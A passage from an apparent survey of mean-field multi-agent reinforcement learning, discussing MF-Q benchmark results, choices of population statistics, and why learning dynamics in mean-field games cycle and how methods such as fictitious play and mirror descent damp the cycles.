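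The MF-Q results agreed closely with the simulation. At a temperature of 0.9 most sites pointed the same way, at about 1.2 the grid broke up into patches, and above that it became disordered. MF-Q gave nearly the same transition temperature, although the agents learned the reward only from experience. The estimates were less accurate near the transition, where the sites behaved more randomly.

This confirms that 400 agents can learn at once and reach the right collective behaviour. But it is an easy case for the approximation, because the reward is a sum over pairs and depends on the neighbours only through their average. There is also only one time step, so agents never have to predict how the others will behave later.

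The result shows how the method differs from mean-field theory in physics, which replaces a site's neighbours with the average of the whole magnet. On a square grid, that theory overestimates the transition temperature by about 76%. MF-Q probably avoids the error because each agent responds to what its own four neighbours did.

### Battles between two armies

The third test was a battle on a grid between two armies of 64 agents. An agent earns a reward of 5 for killing an opponent and 0.2 for hitting one. It loses 0.1 for attacking an empty square or being attacked, and 0.005 for each move. Yang and colleagues trained each method against itself for 2,000 rounds, then ran battles between the methods.

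MF-Q beat independent Q-learning and both actor-critic methods. Independent Q-learning also beat MF-AC, even though only MF-AC had the average action, so the choice between Q-learning and actor-critic mattered more in this game than seeing the average action. Yang and colleagues suggest that reusing old experience in random order made Q-learning more stable, and that its tendency to overestimate values may have helped agents find good responses while the others were still changing. They did not test either idea. In smaller armies of eight, MF-AC won 58% of its battles against the plain actor-critic.

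### The method as a baseline

Later experiments on the same battle game have been less favourable to the average action. Zheng and colleagues trained agents in battles with 128 agents in total, then tested them at that size and, without further training, in larger battles. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of team reward over three runs.

| Agents | Q-learning | MF-Q | Actor-critic | MF-AC |
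|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 187 ± 66 | 174 ± 71 | 306 ± 23 | 318 ± 29 |
| 288 | 138 ± 306 | 92 ± 108 | 566 ± 182 | 551 ± 68 |
| 512 | 428 ± 542 | 176 ± 218 | 964 ± 373 | 1,019 ± 145 |

MF-Q scored below plain Q-learning at every size, and MF-AC scored about the same as the plain actor-critic. Both actor-critic methods beat both Q-learning methods, the reverse of the 2018 result. With three runs and such large spreads, the differences between a method and its mean-field version could easily be due to chance. Results varied less between runs with the average action than without it in the two larger battles, which is more encouraging but could also easily be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues' method, which sorts agents into groups and averages within each group, scored highest at all three sizes.

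*Multi-scale mean field learning for adaptive decision making in multi-agent systems* compares MF-Q with three of its descendants in battles of 128 against 128. MF-Q was the weakest of the four and won only 12% of its battles against the strongest, which combines the overall average with a weighted average of nearby agents. Yet MF-Q's training reward was very repeatable, averaging 301.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4 over five runs, and it was only about 5% below the strongest method's average of 317.0. Neither the level nor the steadiness of the training reward showed how weak MF-Q was against other opponents.

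In a second task, 256 to 1,024 agents had to leave a simulated railway station. MF-Q had the lowest success rate, and its agents tended to crowd around a single exit. All four methods use population information, so these comparisons show that some statistics work better than the plain average, but not whether using the average is better than using no population information.

Li and colleagues tested an offline version of MF-Q, which learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, with 1,000 agents. They scored each of ten methods from 0 for random play to 100 for an expert. With expert recordings, offline MF-Q scored 94.3 on the Ising model, 72.3 in the battle game and 78.4 on the revised Gaussian Squeeze. Its Ising score was among the best, but three newer methods beat it on the other two tasks. The Ising score somewhat overstates its performance, because MF-Q agents had produced the recordings.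 It fell to 89.3 when the recordings came from another method.

The same experiments also test population information more directly, though for a different method. Li and colleagues' own system generates plans for all agents, with a term that links each agent's plan to those of the others. Removing that term lowered performance by 11.7 points on the Ising model and by 40.8 on Gaussian Squeeze, where the reward depends on the whole population.

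## Which population statistic is enough when agents differ, act at different times or share shocks?

MF-Q gives each agent the average action of the others. That average can leave out a lot in a real warehouse, where some robots may be charging and taking no action, thirty may be carrying heavy loads, and a power cut may stop them all at once. Each of these problems needs a different statistic.

### What a statistic has to do

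A population statistic is sufficient if an agent that knows it gains nothing from also knowing who is where and who did what. If $m$ is the statistic, the agent's reward and next state depend only on $m$ and on the agent's own state and action:

$$r^i = r(s^i, a^i, m), \qquad s^i_{\text{next}} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s^i, a^i, m).$$

An insufficient statistic makes training noisier. It gives the value network the same input for situations with different returns, so the network cannot predict some of the variation in returns. If the mix of these situations shifts as the agents learn, the network's targets also drift.

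A full list of every agent's state and action is always sufficient, but it grows with the population. Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, therefore also requires that the statistic's size not depend on $N$ and that the statistic exist at every step, regardless of which agents act.

A statistic can be sufficient for one step but not for planning ahead. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) prove this with a two-step game in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*. All agents start in the same place and move to room U or room V. The population has no effect on this move, so even a constant is a sufficient statistic for it. At the next step, an agent in room U receives a reward equal to the fraction of the population in that room. Going to U is therefore worth 1 if everyone else goes there and 0 if nobody else does, although the statistic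 and the full population distribution at the start are the same in both cases. To plan ahead, an agent has to know the others' policy or the future values of the statistic.

A compressed statistic may leave out information needed for planning, even when the policy is known. Two traffic patterns can put the same number of cars on every road now, but with the cars heading to different destinations. The current loads determine current travel times, but not what the loads will be in ten minutes. For planning, the statistic must also contain enough information to predict its own next value.

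### Idle agents

The mean action of a population is defined only if every agent acts at each step. Suppose 10 of 100 robots choose an action at each step while the rest wait or charge. Averaging over those 10 ignores the other 90, which still take up space. The average could instead include each idle robot's last action, but Yang argues that this causes a bias that remains however large the population is, because old actions come from old policies.

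The distribution of agents over observations avoids the problem, because an idle robot still has a position and a battery level. If $B$ of the $N$ agents act, the distribution changes according to

$$\mu_{t+1} = \frac{B}{N}\,T(\mu_t, \pi) + \frac{N-B}{N}\,T_0(\mu_t).$$

Here $T(\mu_t, \pi)$ is the usual mean-field update, which gives the next distribution if every agent acts, and $T_0(\mu_t)$ is the next distribution if none does. If all 100 robots are in one zone, 10 of them act, each of those leaves with probability 0.5 and the idle ones stay put, the formula predicts that 5% of the robots will leave.

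The formula assumes that the acting agents are a random sample of the agents with each observation. If robots can choose only after finishing a job, the observation has to include whether a robot is busy or free.

Yang tested this approach on 100 agents that each choose once among five resources, worth between 0.5 and 1.5. An agent's reward is the value of its resource minus the square of the fraction of agents using it. The trained policy's average reward stayed between 1.109 and 1.158 as the number of agents choosing at the same time ranged from 1 to 100, which is close to the best possible average of about 1.17. If everyone chose at once, the equilibrium would put 62.5% of the agents on the best resource and 37.5% on the second best, and each agent would get 1.109.

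A greedy rule that always takes the highest immediate reward scored 1.107 when agents chose one at a time, but only 0.5 when all chose at once, because they all picked the same resource. With simultaneous choices there is only one decision, so the trained policy beat the greedy rule by randomising, as on the two roads, rather than by planning several steps ahead.

Planning matters more in a second game, where agents choose among five servers over 80 steps. Only free agents choose, so the number acting changes from step to step. A server slows to a fifth of its speed when its queue exceeds its capacity, and the most rewarding server has the smallest capacity. With 50 agents, the trained policy earned 8.29 per agent, while the greedy rule earned 6.38. With 100 agents, the trained policy earned 4.59 and the greedy rule earned 3.80.

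So the distribution is a workable input when agents act at different times. We don't yet know whether it works better than a mean action filled in with old actions, because Yang compared the trained policy only with the greedy rule.

The theory behind the method is less secure. Yang proves that there is exactly one equilibrium however many agents act at each step, but the proof needs a condition that, as written, holds only if places become more valuable as they get more crowded. Yang describes the condition as natural for congestion, where crowding makes places less valuable, so the sign is probably a mistake. Correcting the sign would not be enough, because the theorem also requires crowding to affect values more strongly than its other assumptions allow, at least for distributions that stay constant over time.

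### Agents of different kinds

If the differences between agents are known and permanent, the simplest remedy is to make an agent's type part of its state, as *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does. In a warehouse with ten zones, where 30 of 200 robots carry heavy loads, the distribution then has 20 fractions instead of ten, one for each combination of zone and type. Robots of the same type are interchangeable, so the distribution is sufficient again.

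However, each group is smaller than the whole population, so its fractions fluctuate more. In the earlier example, where each robot has a 20% chance of being in a certain zone, the standard deviation of the fraction in that zone rises from 2.8 percentage points for all 200 robots to 7.3 points for the 30 heavy ones. If every robot were a different type, the distribution would be no shorter than the full list.

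Often nobody knows in advance which differences between agents matter. Bi-level Mean Field, the method that Zheng and colleagues tested against MF-Q and MF-AC in the battle game, learns the groups during training. A neural network compresses each agent's state, observation and action into a short code. It is trained so that a second network can reconstruct the agent's state and action from the code, and so that the code helps predict the value of the agent's next state. A standard clustering algorithm then groups agents with similar codes, and regroups them at regular intervals because their situations change.

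Each agent's value function receives two averages:

$$Q^j(s, a^j, \bar a_{\text{own}}, \bar a_{\text{other}}).$$

Here $\bar a_{\text{own}}$ is the average action of the agent's own group, and $\bar a_{\text{other}}$ is an average over the other groups, weighted by the learned importance of each. The size of the input therefore doesn't depend on the number of groups.

Grouping helps if it separates agents that behave differently, because averaging identical actions causes no error. But combining the other groups into one average adds another error. Zheng and colleagues prove only that the total error is at most twice the error bound for a single average, so the theory does not show that grouping is more accurate.

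The experiments are more encouraging. In the battle game with 128 agents, Bi-level Mean Field scored 397 ± 15 over three runs, compared with 318 ± 29 for MF-AC, the best of the older methods. With 512 agents, the scores were 1,189 ± 348 and 1,019 ± 145, so the advantage is less certain. Removing the learned groups lowered the final score and slowed learning. The number of groups made little difference once it was large enough.

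An alternative called GAT-MF gives each neighbour its own weight, which requires a calculation for every pair of agents. In a task where 50 firefighters put out 50 burning houses, Zheng and colleagues' method performed slightly better than GAT-MF and used 31% less computing time.

However, agents on the same side in these tasks seem to have the same abilities, so the learned groups probably captured differences in position and current behaviour. How well such groups would separate the heavily loaded robots from the rest remains untested.

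### Leaders and shared shocks

A larger population does not average out a shock that affects every agent. Suppose each robot has a 10% chance of being in a zone when the main aisle is open and a 30% chance when it is blocked, and the aisle is blocked half the time. The fraction of robots in the zone averages 20%, with a standard deviation of 10.4 percentage points for 200 robots and still 10 points for infinitely many. Once the state of the aisle is known, the standard deviation for 200 robots falls to about 2 points if it is open and 3 if it is blocked, and it shrinks to zero as the population grows.

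Cui, Fabian and colleagues (2024), in *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build this idea into mean-field control. They call an agent minor if it matters only through the distribution, and major if it can affect the whole system by itself. In one of their examples, the minor agents are delivery drones and the major agent is the truck that carries their parcels. If the major agent is in state $x^0$ and takes action $u^0$, the distribution of the minor agents in an infinite population changes according to

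$$\mu_{t+1} = T(x^0_t, u^0_t, \mu_t, \pi_t).$$

Given the major agent's state and action, the next distribution is fully predictable. The distribution remains random overall because the major agent's movements and decisions can be random. The planner's state is therefore the pair $(x^0, \mu)$. Adding a few more major agents is straightforward, but each one enlarges this state.

Common noise can be modelled as a major agent that takes no actions. If each shock is independent of the last, a planner that observes the current distribution needs no record of past shocks. But a shock that persists, such as an aisle blocked for an hour, helps to predict the next distribution, so the state has to include it.

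The resulting algorithm, M3FPPO, works much like Dec-POMFPPO. Its upper-level policy receives the major agent's state and the distribution, then chooses the major agent's action and one rule for all the minor agents. Cui and colleagues compared it with IPPO and MAPPO on five tasks with 20 minor agents, where higher scores are better.

| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | M3FPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a moving target pattern | −43.9 | −26.0 | −22.2 |
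| Keep formation around a leader | −51.1 | −101.1 | −63.9 |
| Stay near a moving bar but avoid crowds | −350.3 | −342.9 | −303.5 |
| Collect parcels for a truck | 735 | 804 | 1,479 |
| Push a large object to a target | −27.1 | −26.7 | −31.3 |

M3FPPO came first on three tasks and nearly doubled the next best score on the parcel task. This is a strong result for so few agents, especially since M3FPPO makes all minor agents in the same part of the space follow the same rule.

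Cui and colleagues report that M3FPPO trained stably and that IPPO and MAPPO could be less stable. But all three methods used the same settings, including large batches, which may have suited M3FPPO better. The training curves come from three runs per task, except for the parcel task, which had two, and the table shows only the best trained policy of each method.

IPPO and MAPPO also received the distribution and the major agent's state as inputs. The table therefore compares a central rule with individual choices, and provides little evidence about the value of the statistic. Training M3FPPO with and without the major agent's state would be a direct test.

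### Distributions that are too large to represent

When positions are continuous, a learner needs a shorter description of the distribution. Cui and colleagues use a histogram, usually with 49 bins. Finer bins preserve more detail but make the counts noisier. If 300 agents are placed uniformly at random, each of the 49 bins holds about six on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4, or about 40% of the count. With seven bins this falls to 14%, but the histogram can't distinguish agents at opposite ends of the same wide bin.

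A smoothed histogram, or kernel representation, uses reference points like those in Dec-POMFPPO. More agents then contribute to each number, but sharp boundaries are blurred. In Dec-POMFPPO's gathering task, bins worked better in few dimensions, and reference points worked better in many. Cui and colleagues suggest that kernels might improve M3FPPO but do not test them.

Both descriptions record where the agents are, whether or not each detail affects the reward. Makkar and colleagues instead learn which details matter. A neural network $f$ turns each agent's state $x$ and action $a$ into a short list of numbers, and the statistic is the average of these lists over the population:

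$$m = \sum_{x,a} \nu(x, a)\, f(x, a),$$

where $\nu$ is the fraction of agents with each combination of state and action. The system trains $f$ together with a network that predicts rewards from $m$, so $f$ learns to keep whatever improves the predictions.

Their test is a routing game. Agents travel from one of five origins to one of five destinations through two layers of four nodes each. An agent's origin and destination are its state, and the two nodes it passes through are its action. This gives 25 states and 16 actions, so the full distribution consists of 400 fractions. But an agent's travel time depends only on how crowded its three roads are, and the network has 56 roads. The 56 road loads are therefore a sufficient statistic, although the learner is not given this information in advance.

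Makkar and colleagues trained six reward models on recorded data. Each record contains one agent's route and reward and a random sample of up to 1,024 other agents' routes. The models differ in what they receive about the population:

- nothing
- the average of the agents' raw descriptions
- the learned statistic
- road loads estimated from the sample
- the exact road loads
- a histogram of the sample over all 400 combinations

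The raw average fails because it contains the share of agents at each origin and the share using each pair of intermediate nodes, but not which origins go with which nodes. Suppose half the agents start at origin 1 and half at origin 2, and half go through node 1 and half through node 2. The average is the same whether the agents from origin 1 all go through node 1 or all go through node 2, but different roads fill up in each case. The learned statistic avoids this problem because $f$ processes each agent's whole route before averaging.

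With 200,000 records and samples of 1,024 agents, the two models that received road loads predicted rewards best, about equally well. The model using the learned statistic came next, followed by the one using the raw average and then the one without population data. The models ranked in the same order on the exploitability of the policies computed from them. The learned statistic therefore recovered much of the useful information without being given information about roads.

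The model with the full histogram did worse on average than the model with the learned statistic, even though it had all the information. Makkar and colleagues attribute this to noise in the 400 fractions and to the lack of a built-in structure for finding road loads. The histogram model's narrow layers may also have limited its performance. They have only 20 units each, to keep the number of parameters equal, but 47 of the road loads can vary independently, so the model could not have passed on all the loads even with perfect data. The networks were also still improving when training stopped, so a longer run might change the ranking.

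The game has only one step, so the experiment does not test whether a learned statistic can predict its own later values. Makkar and colleagues prove a guarantee for games with many steps, but the algorithm it covers takes too much computation to run. Part of the error in that guarantee shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of agents in each sample, and adding more records does not remove that part. If a road carries 10% of the traffic, a sample of 16 agents estimates its share with a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, and a sample of 1,024 with 0.9 points.

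### Seeing only some of the agents

A learner can also save computation by using only a sample of the agents. The accuracy of an opinion poll depends mainly on the number of people surveyed, and hardly at all on the country's population. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies the same principle in its SUBSAMPLE-MFQ algorithm.

Its model has one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and $n$ identical local agents. The algorithm learns a value table for a smaller system with the global agent and $k$ local agents. After training, the global agent draws a new random sample of $k$ local agents at each step and acts as if they were the whole population. Each local agent does the same with $k-1$ others.

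If no reward component exceeds its limit and the limits add up to $\tilde r$, the loss compared with the best policy is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{\tilde r}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{n-k+1}{2nk}\, L} \;+\; \frac{4}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $L$ is a logarithm that grows slowly with $k$. For large populations, the loss therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$ and barely depends on $n$.

An example system has 1,000 local agents, each with two states and two actions, and a global agent with five states and two actions. Here $\gamma = 0.9$, and the total reward per step lies between 0 and 1, so $\tilde r = 1$. The value table needs 40 entries for each way of dividing the other $k-1$ agents among the four combinations of state and action.

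| Sample size $k$ | Table entries | Standard error when measuring a 50% share | Guaranteed limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,800 | 15.7 points | 91 |
| 100 | 6.9 million | 4.7 points | 32 |
| 1,000 (everyone) | 6.7 billion | 0 | 0.5 |

A sample of 100 agents measures the population fairly well and needs a table only about a thousandth of the full size. But halving the error takes four times as many agents and about 64 times as many table entries.

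The guarantee is much too loose to be useful here. The highest possible return is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so a limit of 32 or 91 on the loss rules nothing out. In this example the limit drops below 10 only when the sample includes about 580 of the 1,000 agents. The theorem also requires about $4 \times 10^{15}$ simulated transitions per table entry in each update, even with $k = 10$. Actual performance is probably far better than these limits suggest, and *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that policies in its simulations improved steadily with $k$.

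Random samples can miss small groups. If ten of the 1,000 agents have broken down, a sample of ten contains none of them about 90% of the time. A single influential agent would almost never appear in the sample, so the global agent's state is always visible in this model. The model also assumes that local agents do not directly affect one another's movements, so it does not cover robots that block each other in an aisle.

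SUBSAMPLE-MFQ still needs local agents to sample one another, which may take more communication than a real system can provide. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) presents a version in which the global agent sees $k$ local agents per step, and each local agent sees only itself and the global agent. An example is a server that trains a shared model on many phones but can contact only a few at a time.

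Training alternates between the two sides. The global agent learns a good response to the local agents' fixed policy, then the local agents learn a good shared response to the global agent's fixed policy. Each side's partner therefore stays the same while that side learns. The local agents' problem is complicated because the global agent's next action depends on a sample that they cannot see. Anand and Karmarkar rewrite this problem as a series of short episodes that a standard single-agent method can solve.

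The procedure provably reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. This is a weaker target than the team optimum of SUBSAMPLE-MFQ. Both sides share one reward, and the updates raise it until neither side can gain much by changing alone. The procedure can therefore stop at a poor equilibrium, like the two hunters who settle for hare.

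## Why can learning cycle when agents compete, and what damps the cycles?

The "solve, roll out and repeat" procedure for mean-field games keeps the crowd fixed while the representative agent learns, but the crowd changes between rounds and may never settle. It can cycle even when agents are only choosing between two roads.

### Everyone switches at once

Suppose a large population of drivers chooses every day between roads A and B. Unlike the wide road in the earlier example, both roads slow down as they fill up, and the travel time on each equals the share of the population that uses it. If a share $p$ takes road A, the travel times are $p$ on A and $1-p$ on B. The only equilibrium is an even split, with a travel time of 0.5 for every driver.

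If 60% of drivers take road A, the best response is to take B, where the cost is 0.4 instead of 0.6. Every driver has the same reason to choose B, so the next day they all take it. Road A is then empty, so the day after that they all take A. The population keeps alternating between the two roads forever, and each driver's cost is 1, twice the equilibrium cost.

Each driver responds correctly to the previous day's traffic, but they all correct the same imbalance at the same time. The process involves no randomness, so larger batches of data would not help. The training curve is flat even though exploitability is 1, the highest the game allows, as with two programs that always play rock.

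In *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, Guo and Laurière (2026) found the same behaviour in a larger game. Agents move around a concert room, a 15-by-15 grid where two points on the bottom wall attract them and crowded cells lower their reward. Repeated best responses kept oscillating at high exploitability over 1,000 updates. Guo and Laurière calculated the distributions exactly instead of simulating individual agents, so sampling noise cannot explain the oscillation.

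### Responding to the average of the past

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, computes the best response to the average of all past behaviour. Suppose the average share on road A starts at 0.6. The best response sends everyone to B, so the share on A is 0 and the average falls to 0.3. The next response sends everyone to A, and the average becomes $(0.6 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.533$. The next two averages are 0.4 and 0.52. The $k$-th average is within $0.4/k$ of one half, so by the hundredth the error is at most 0.4 percentage points.

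Only the average settles, because each new best response still sends everyone to one road. The useful output is therefore the averaged policy, which here picks each road half the time. In a game with several steps, the average at each state has to weight each round's policy by the share of agents that reached that state. If 10% of the agents pass through a zone in one round and all turn left, and 30% pass through it in another and all turn right, the averaged policy turns left 25% of the time, not 50%. If the crowd also affects how agents move, a population that follows the averaged policy may not reproduce the averaged distribution.

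Fictitious play gives each new response less weight than the last. A fixed weight would make the cycle smaller but would not remove it. If every response had a weight of 10%, for example, the average would end up alternating between 47.4% and 52.6%.

### Softening the response

Another remedy is to make the response itself less abrupt. With a softmax rule, like the one MF-Q uses to choose actions, the next share on road A is

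$$p_{\text{next}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(2p-1)}},$$

where $2p-1$ is the extra cost of road A and $\beta$ is the sharpness of the response. A very large $\beta$ gives almost exact best responses, and $\beta = 0$ gives a coin toss whatever the traffic.

Near the even split, each update multiplies the deviation from one half by about $-\beta/2$. With $\beta = 1$, a share of 0.6 becomes 0.450, then 0.525, then 0.488, and converges to one half. If $\beta$ is above 2, the deviations grow until the population alternates between two values. At $\beta = 4$ these are about 0.02 and 0.98, hardly better than the original cycle.

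Softening also biases the split between the roads, although the symmetry of this example hides it. If road B has an added toll of 0.2, the costs are equal when 60% of drivers take A, but softmax with $\beta = 1$ settles near 53.3%. Road B then costs 0.667 and road A costs 0.533, but the rule sends almost half the drivers to B because it responds weakly to a difference of that size. A higher $\beta$ reduces this bias but eventually brings back the cycle. Just before cycling begins, the share on A is still only about 55%.

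Damping the updates eases this conflict. If the population moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the softmax response each time, a result from Guo and Laurière guarantees convergence when

$$\alpha < \frac{2}{1+\beta/2}.$$

For $\beta = 20$ the limit is 0.18. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the share on A settles at 59.1%, close to the equilibrium.

Damping works here because the drivers overcorrect. It cannot help if the response pushes the population further from the equilibrium in the same direction. Suppose drivers like to travel in convoy, so they prefer the busier road. If the roads are otherwise identical, an even split is an equilibrium, but for $\beta$ above 2 any small majority grows, however small the steps. The population ends up mostly on one road, and the starting point determines which.

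### Adding up past returns

Online mirror descent keeps a running total of each action's estimated returns and applies softmax to the totals. Even a small cost difference accumulates in these totals, so drivers keep moving to the cheaper road until the costs are equal, which removes the bias. In the game with the toll, with a step size of 1, the share of drivers on A goes from 0.5 to 0.550, 0.575 and 0.587, and converges to 0.6.

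Each round also takes less computation than in fictitious play, because the algorithm only evaluates the current policy against the distribution it produces, without training a new best response.

The steps still have to be small enough for the shares to converge. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analysed the same update on two roads, under the name multiplicative weights. Its result implies that in the game without the toll, the shares converge for step sizes up to 4. With larger steps, almost every starting point leads to a cycle between two values.

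When the equilibrium is not an even split, large enough steps cause chaos. Some pairs of starting points then lead to sequences that repeatedly come very close together and separate again. The time-averaged share of drivers on each road still converges exactly to the equilibrium. Average traffic counts would therefore look as if the drivers had found the equilibrium, even though in the symmetric game their average cost can approach twice the optimum.

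This analysis also shows how a larger population can destabilise learning without adding any noise. If a road's cost depends on the number of cars instead of their share, doubling the traffic doubles every cost difference, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1% and a cost of half a unit per car, learning on two identical roads is stable up to about 800 cars. Beyond that, the designer has to lower the learning rate or divide the costs by the population size.

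The concert room shows a similar sensitivity, with the right step size depending on how strongly the agents affected one another. With a low congestion cost, online mirror descent with a step size of 0.1 had the lowest exploitability of the eight configurations, 0.0077. When Guo and Laurière raised the congestion cost tenfold, the same step size left exploitability high, while a step size of 0.01 brought it down to 0.66. Fictitious play with a softmax response did slightly better, at 0.53. When the agents' movements were also partly random, plain fictitious play had the lowest exploitability, 0.17.

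Fictitious play and online mirror descent are harder to use with neural networks, because fictitious play has to store all past best responses and online mirror descent has to add up the outputs of all past value networks. In *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Laurière and colleagues (2024) avoid this sum by using Munchausen reinforcement learning, a technique from single-agent learning. They train one network with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, which has the same effect as the running total. The network also receives the population distribution, so the policy can handle different starting distributions. In tests where agents had to spread out over one room or four connected rooms, this method converged better than a neural version of fictitious play. Wu and colleagues have not proved that it converges in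 general.

### Contraction and monotonicity

Most convergence proofs rely on one of two properties. The first is contraction, which means that a map always shrinks the distance between two inputs by at least some fixed factor. If the full update from one guess about the population to the next is a contraction, there is only one equilibrium, and simply repeating the update converges to it.

Exact best responses almost never meet this condition. On the two roads, a change from 49.9% to 50.1% on road A moves the whole population from A to B. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this is typical of finite games with a fixed number of steps. Any update rule that picks a single deterministic best response either does not depend on the population at all or can change abruptly in this way.

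Even when the best response is smooth, the known condition for convergence is very strict. Guo and Laurière prove convergence if the best response's sensitivity to the crowd, multiplied by a bound on the crowd's sensitivity to the policy, is below 1. With five states, three actions and ten moves, that bound is at least $6 \times 10^{11}$, so the best response would have to be almost constant to meet the condition.

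The other property is Lasry–Lions monotonicity, which describes games where agents do better by avoiding crowds. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of the population that is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The condition requires that for any two different distributions $\nu$ and $\nu'$,

$$\sum_{s,a} \big[\,r(s,a,\nu) - r(s,a,\nu')\,\big]\big[\,\nu(s,a) - \nu'(s,a)\,\big] < 0,$$

so on balance, options become less rewarding as they become more popular. The crowd must also have no effect on how agents move between states. On the two roads the sum is $-2(p-p')^2$, so the condition holds. If drivers prefer the busier road, the sum is positive and the condition fails. It also fails for warehouse robots that block one another in an aisle, because the crowd then affects their movements.

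Monotonicity implies that all equilibria have the same distribution, but repeated best responses can still fail to converge, as in the example of the two roads. Monotonicity does help guarantee convergence for methods that change the policy more gradually.

| Method | Main conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated best response | The update is a contraction | Error shrinks by a fixed factor per round |
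| Fictitious play | Monotone rewards; movements independent of the crowd | Exploitability of the average falls as $1/t$ in continuous time |
| Fictitious play | A potential exists | Exploitability falls as $\sqrt{\ln k / k}$ after $k$ rounds |
| Online mirror descent | Monotone rewards; movements independent of the crowd | Convergence in continuous time; real steps must also be small enough |
| Entropy regularisation | Smooth rewards and movements; high enough temperature | Error shrinks by a fixed factor per round, but towards a biased solution |

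Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020) prove the $1/t$ rate for fictitious play in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, and also allow for common noise. Their proof treats learning as continuous in time. *Finite mean field games* (2018) proves convergence for discrete rounds when costs are monotone and change gradually with the distribution. *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (2021) extends the analysis of fictitious play to several populations under a weaker form of monotonicity.

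A potential is a single function whose slope gives every agent's incentive to switch. For the two roads it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big)$, whose slope $2p-1$ is the difference between the two costs. Each round of fictitious play finds the extreme choice that lowers the potential fastest, such as sending everyone to B, and moves part of the way there. A standard optimisation method takes the same kind of step, and *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (2021) uses this connection to derive the rate in the table.

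Policies can still cycle under weak monotonicity, where the sum may also be zero. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) shows that under mirror descent, only the average of the policies over time is then guaranteed to converge. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the sum is exactly zero and the policies circle around the equilibrium. The policies themselves converge if the sum is always below zero by a margin proportional to the squared distance between the distributions.

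Recent methods are designed to make the final policy converge without this margin. The algorithm in *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (2024) penalises agents for moving away from the previous round's policy and has them respond to the distribution they are about to create. In the two-road example, drivers therefore cannot overshoot the even split. The penalty disappears once the policy stops changing, so it causes no lasting bias, but each round requires solving a separate small game. *A Unified Variational Design of Predictive Mirror Descent in Convex Games* (2026) instead adds a memory of past feedback to reduce the rotation, but its guarantees hold only near a stable equilibrium. Monotonicity remains a standard assumption, and *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (2026) relies on it.

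### Entropy regularisation and average rewards

Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for random behaviour to each agent's reward. The temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus and corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the two-road example. With the bonus, the best response becomes a softmax policy, which changes smoothly with the crowd, and a high enough temperature can turn the update into a contraction, which guarantees convergence. The bonus also shifts the equilibrium away from that of the original game. This bias shrinks to zero as the temperature falls, but the convergence guarantee no longer applies once the temperature is too low for the update to be a contraction.

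Akbaş and colleagues extended this approach to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Earlier proofs limit the influence of the distant future through discounting or a fixed end to the game. Their proof instead requires the influence of each agent's past to fade. At every step, each agent must have at least a minimum chance of landing in a state drawn from one fixed distribution, whatever its current state, its action and the crowd. The crowd's influence on movement must be weaker than this minimum chance. If the temperature is also above an explicit threshold, the game has exactly one equilibrium distribution, and repeated updates converge to it.

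The agents can also learn this equilibrium from a simulator. The algorithm holds the crowd fixed while it estimates action values and transition probabilities, then updates the crowd. With a fixed number of samples per round, the error settles at a level proportional to one over the square root of that number. Removing the error completely requires increasing the number of samples from round to round. The simulator must also reproduce any distribution the algorithm requires, which a real population of robots or drivers cannot do.

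### When every agent learns separately

Real commuters have no simulator and no central learner. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and He, 2025) studies $N$ agents that repeatedly choose among a few actions, as in the two-road game, and learn separately without communicating. Payoffs are noisy, so policies that start out identical drift apart. The paper counters this with a penalty of strength $\tau$ that pulls every policy towards equal probabilities for all actions.

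If agents see the payoff of every action and the payoffs are monotone, the expected exploitability after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\tau\sqrt{N}} + \tau.$$

The last term is the bias from the penalty. A weaker penalty reduces the bias but makes the other two terms larger. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 agents and $\tau = 0.1$, the last two terms are 0.1 each, and the first reaches 0.1 after a million rounds. If each agent sees only the payoff of the action it chose, the corresponding bound takes about 100 million rounds to reach a similar level.

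A million daily commutes would take more than 2,700 years, so these worst-case bounds are of little use for estimating practical learning times. But they show that independent learners can approach an equilibrium without a coordinator, which the proofs for central learners do not establish. Yardim and colleagues also tested their algorithms on city traffic and on access to Tor, an anonymity network whose users each choose an entry point.

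Communication can speed up learning when agents learn separately. In *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, Benjamin and Abate (2026) trained agents in one continuous run, without resetting the population. Each agent trains its own neural network with the Munchausen version of online mirror descent. Agents also exchange policies with their neighbours and tend to adopt the ones that have performed better. They can estimate the population distribution from the agents they see and improve the estimate by sharing it.

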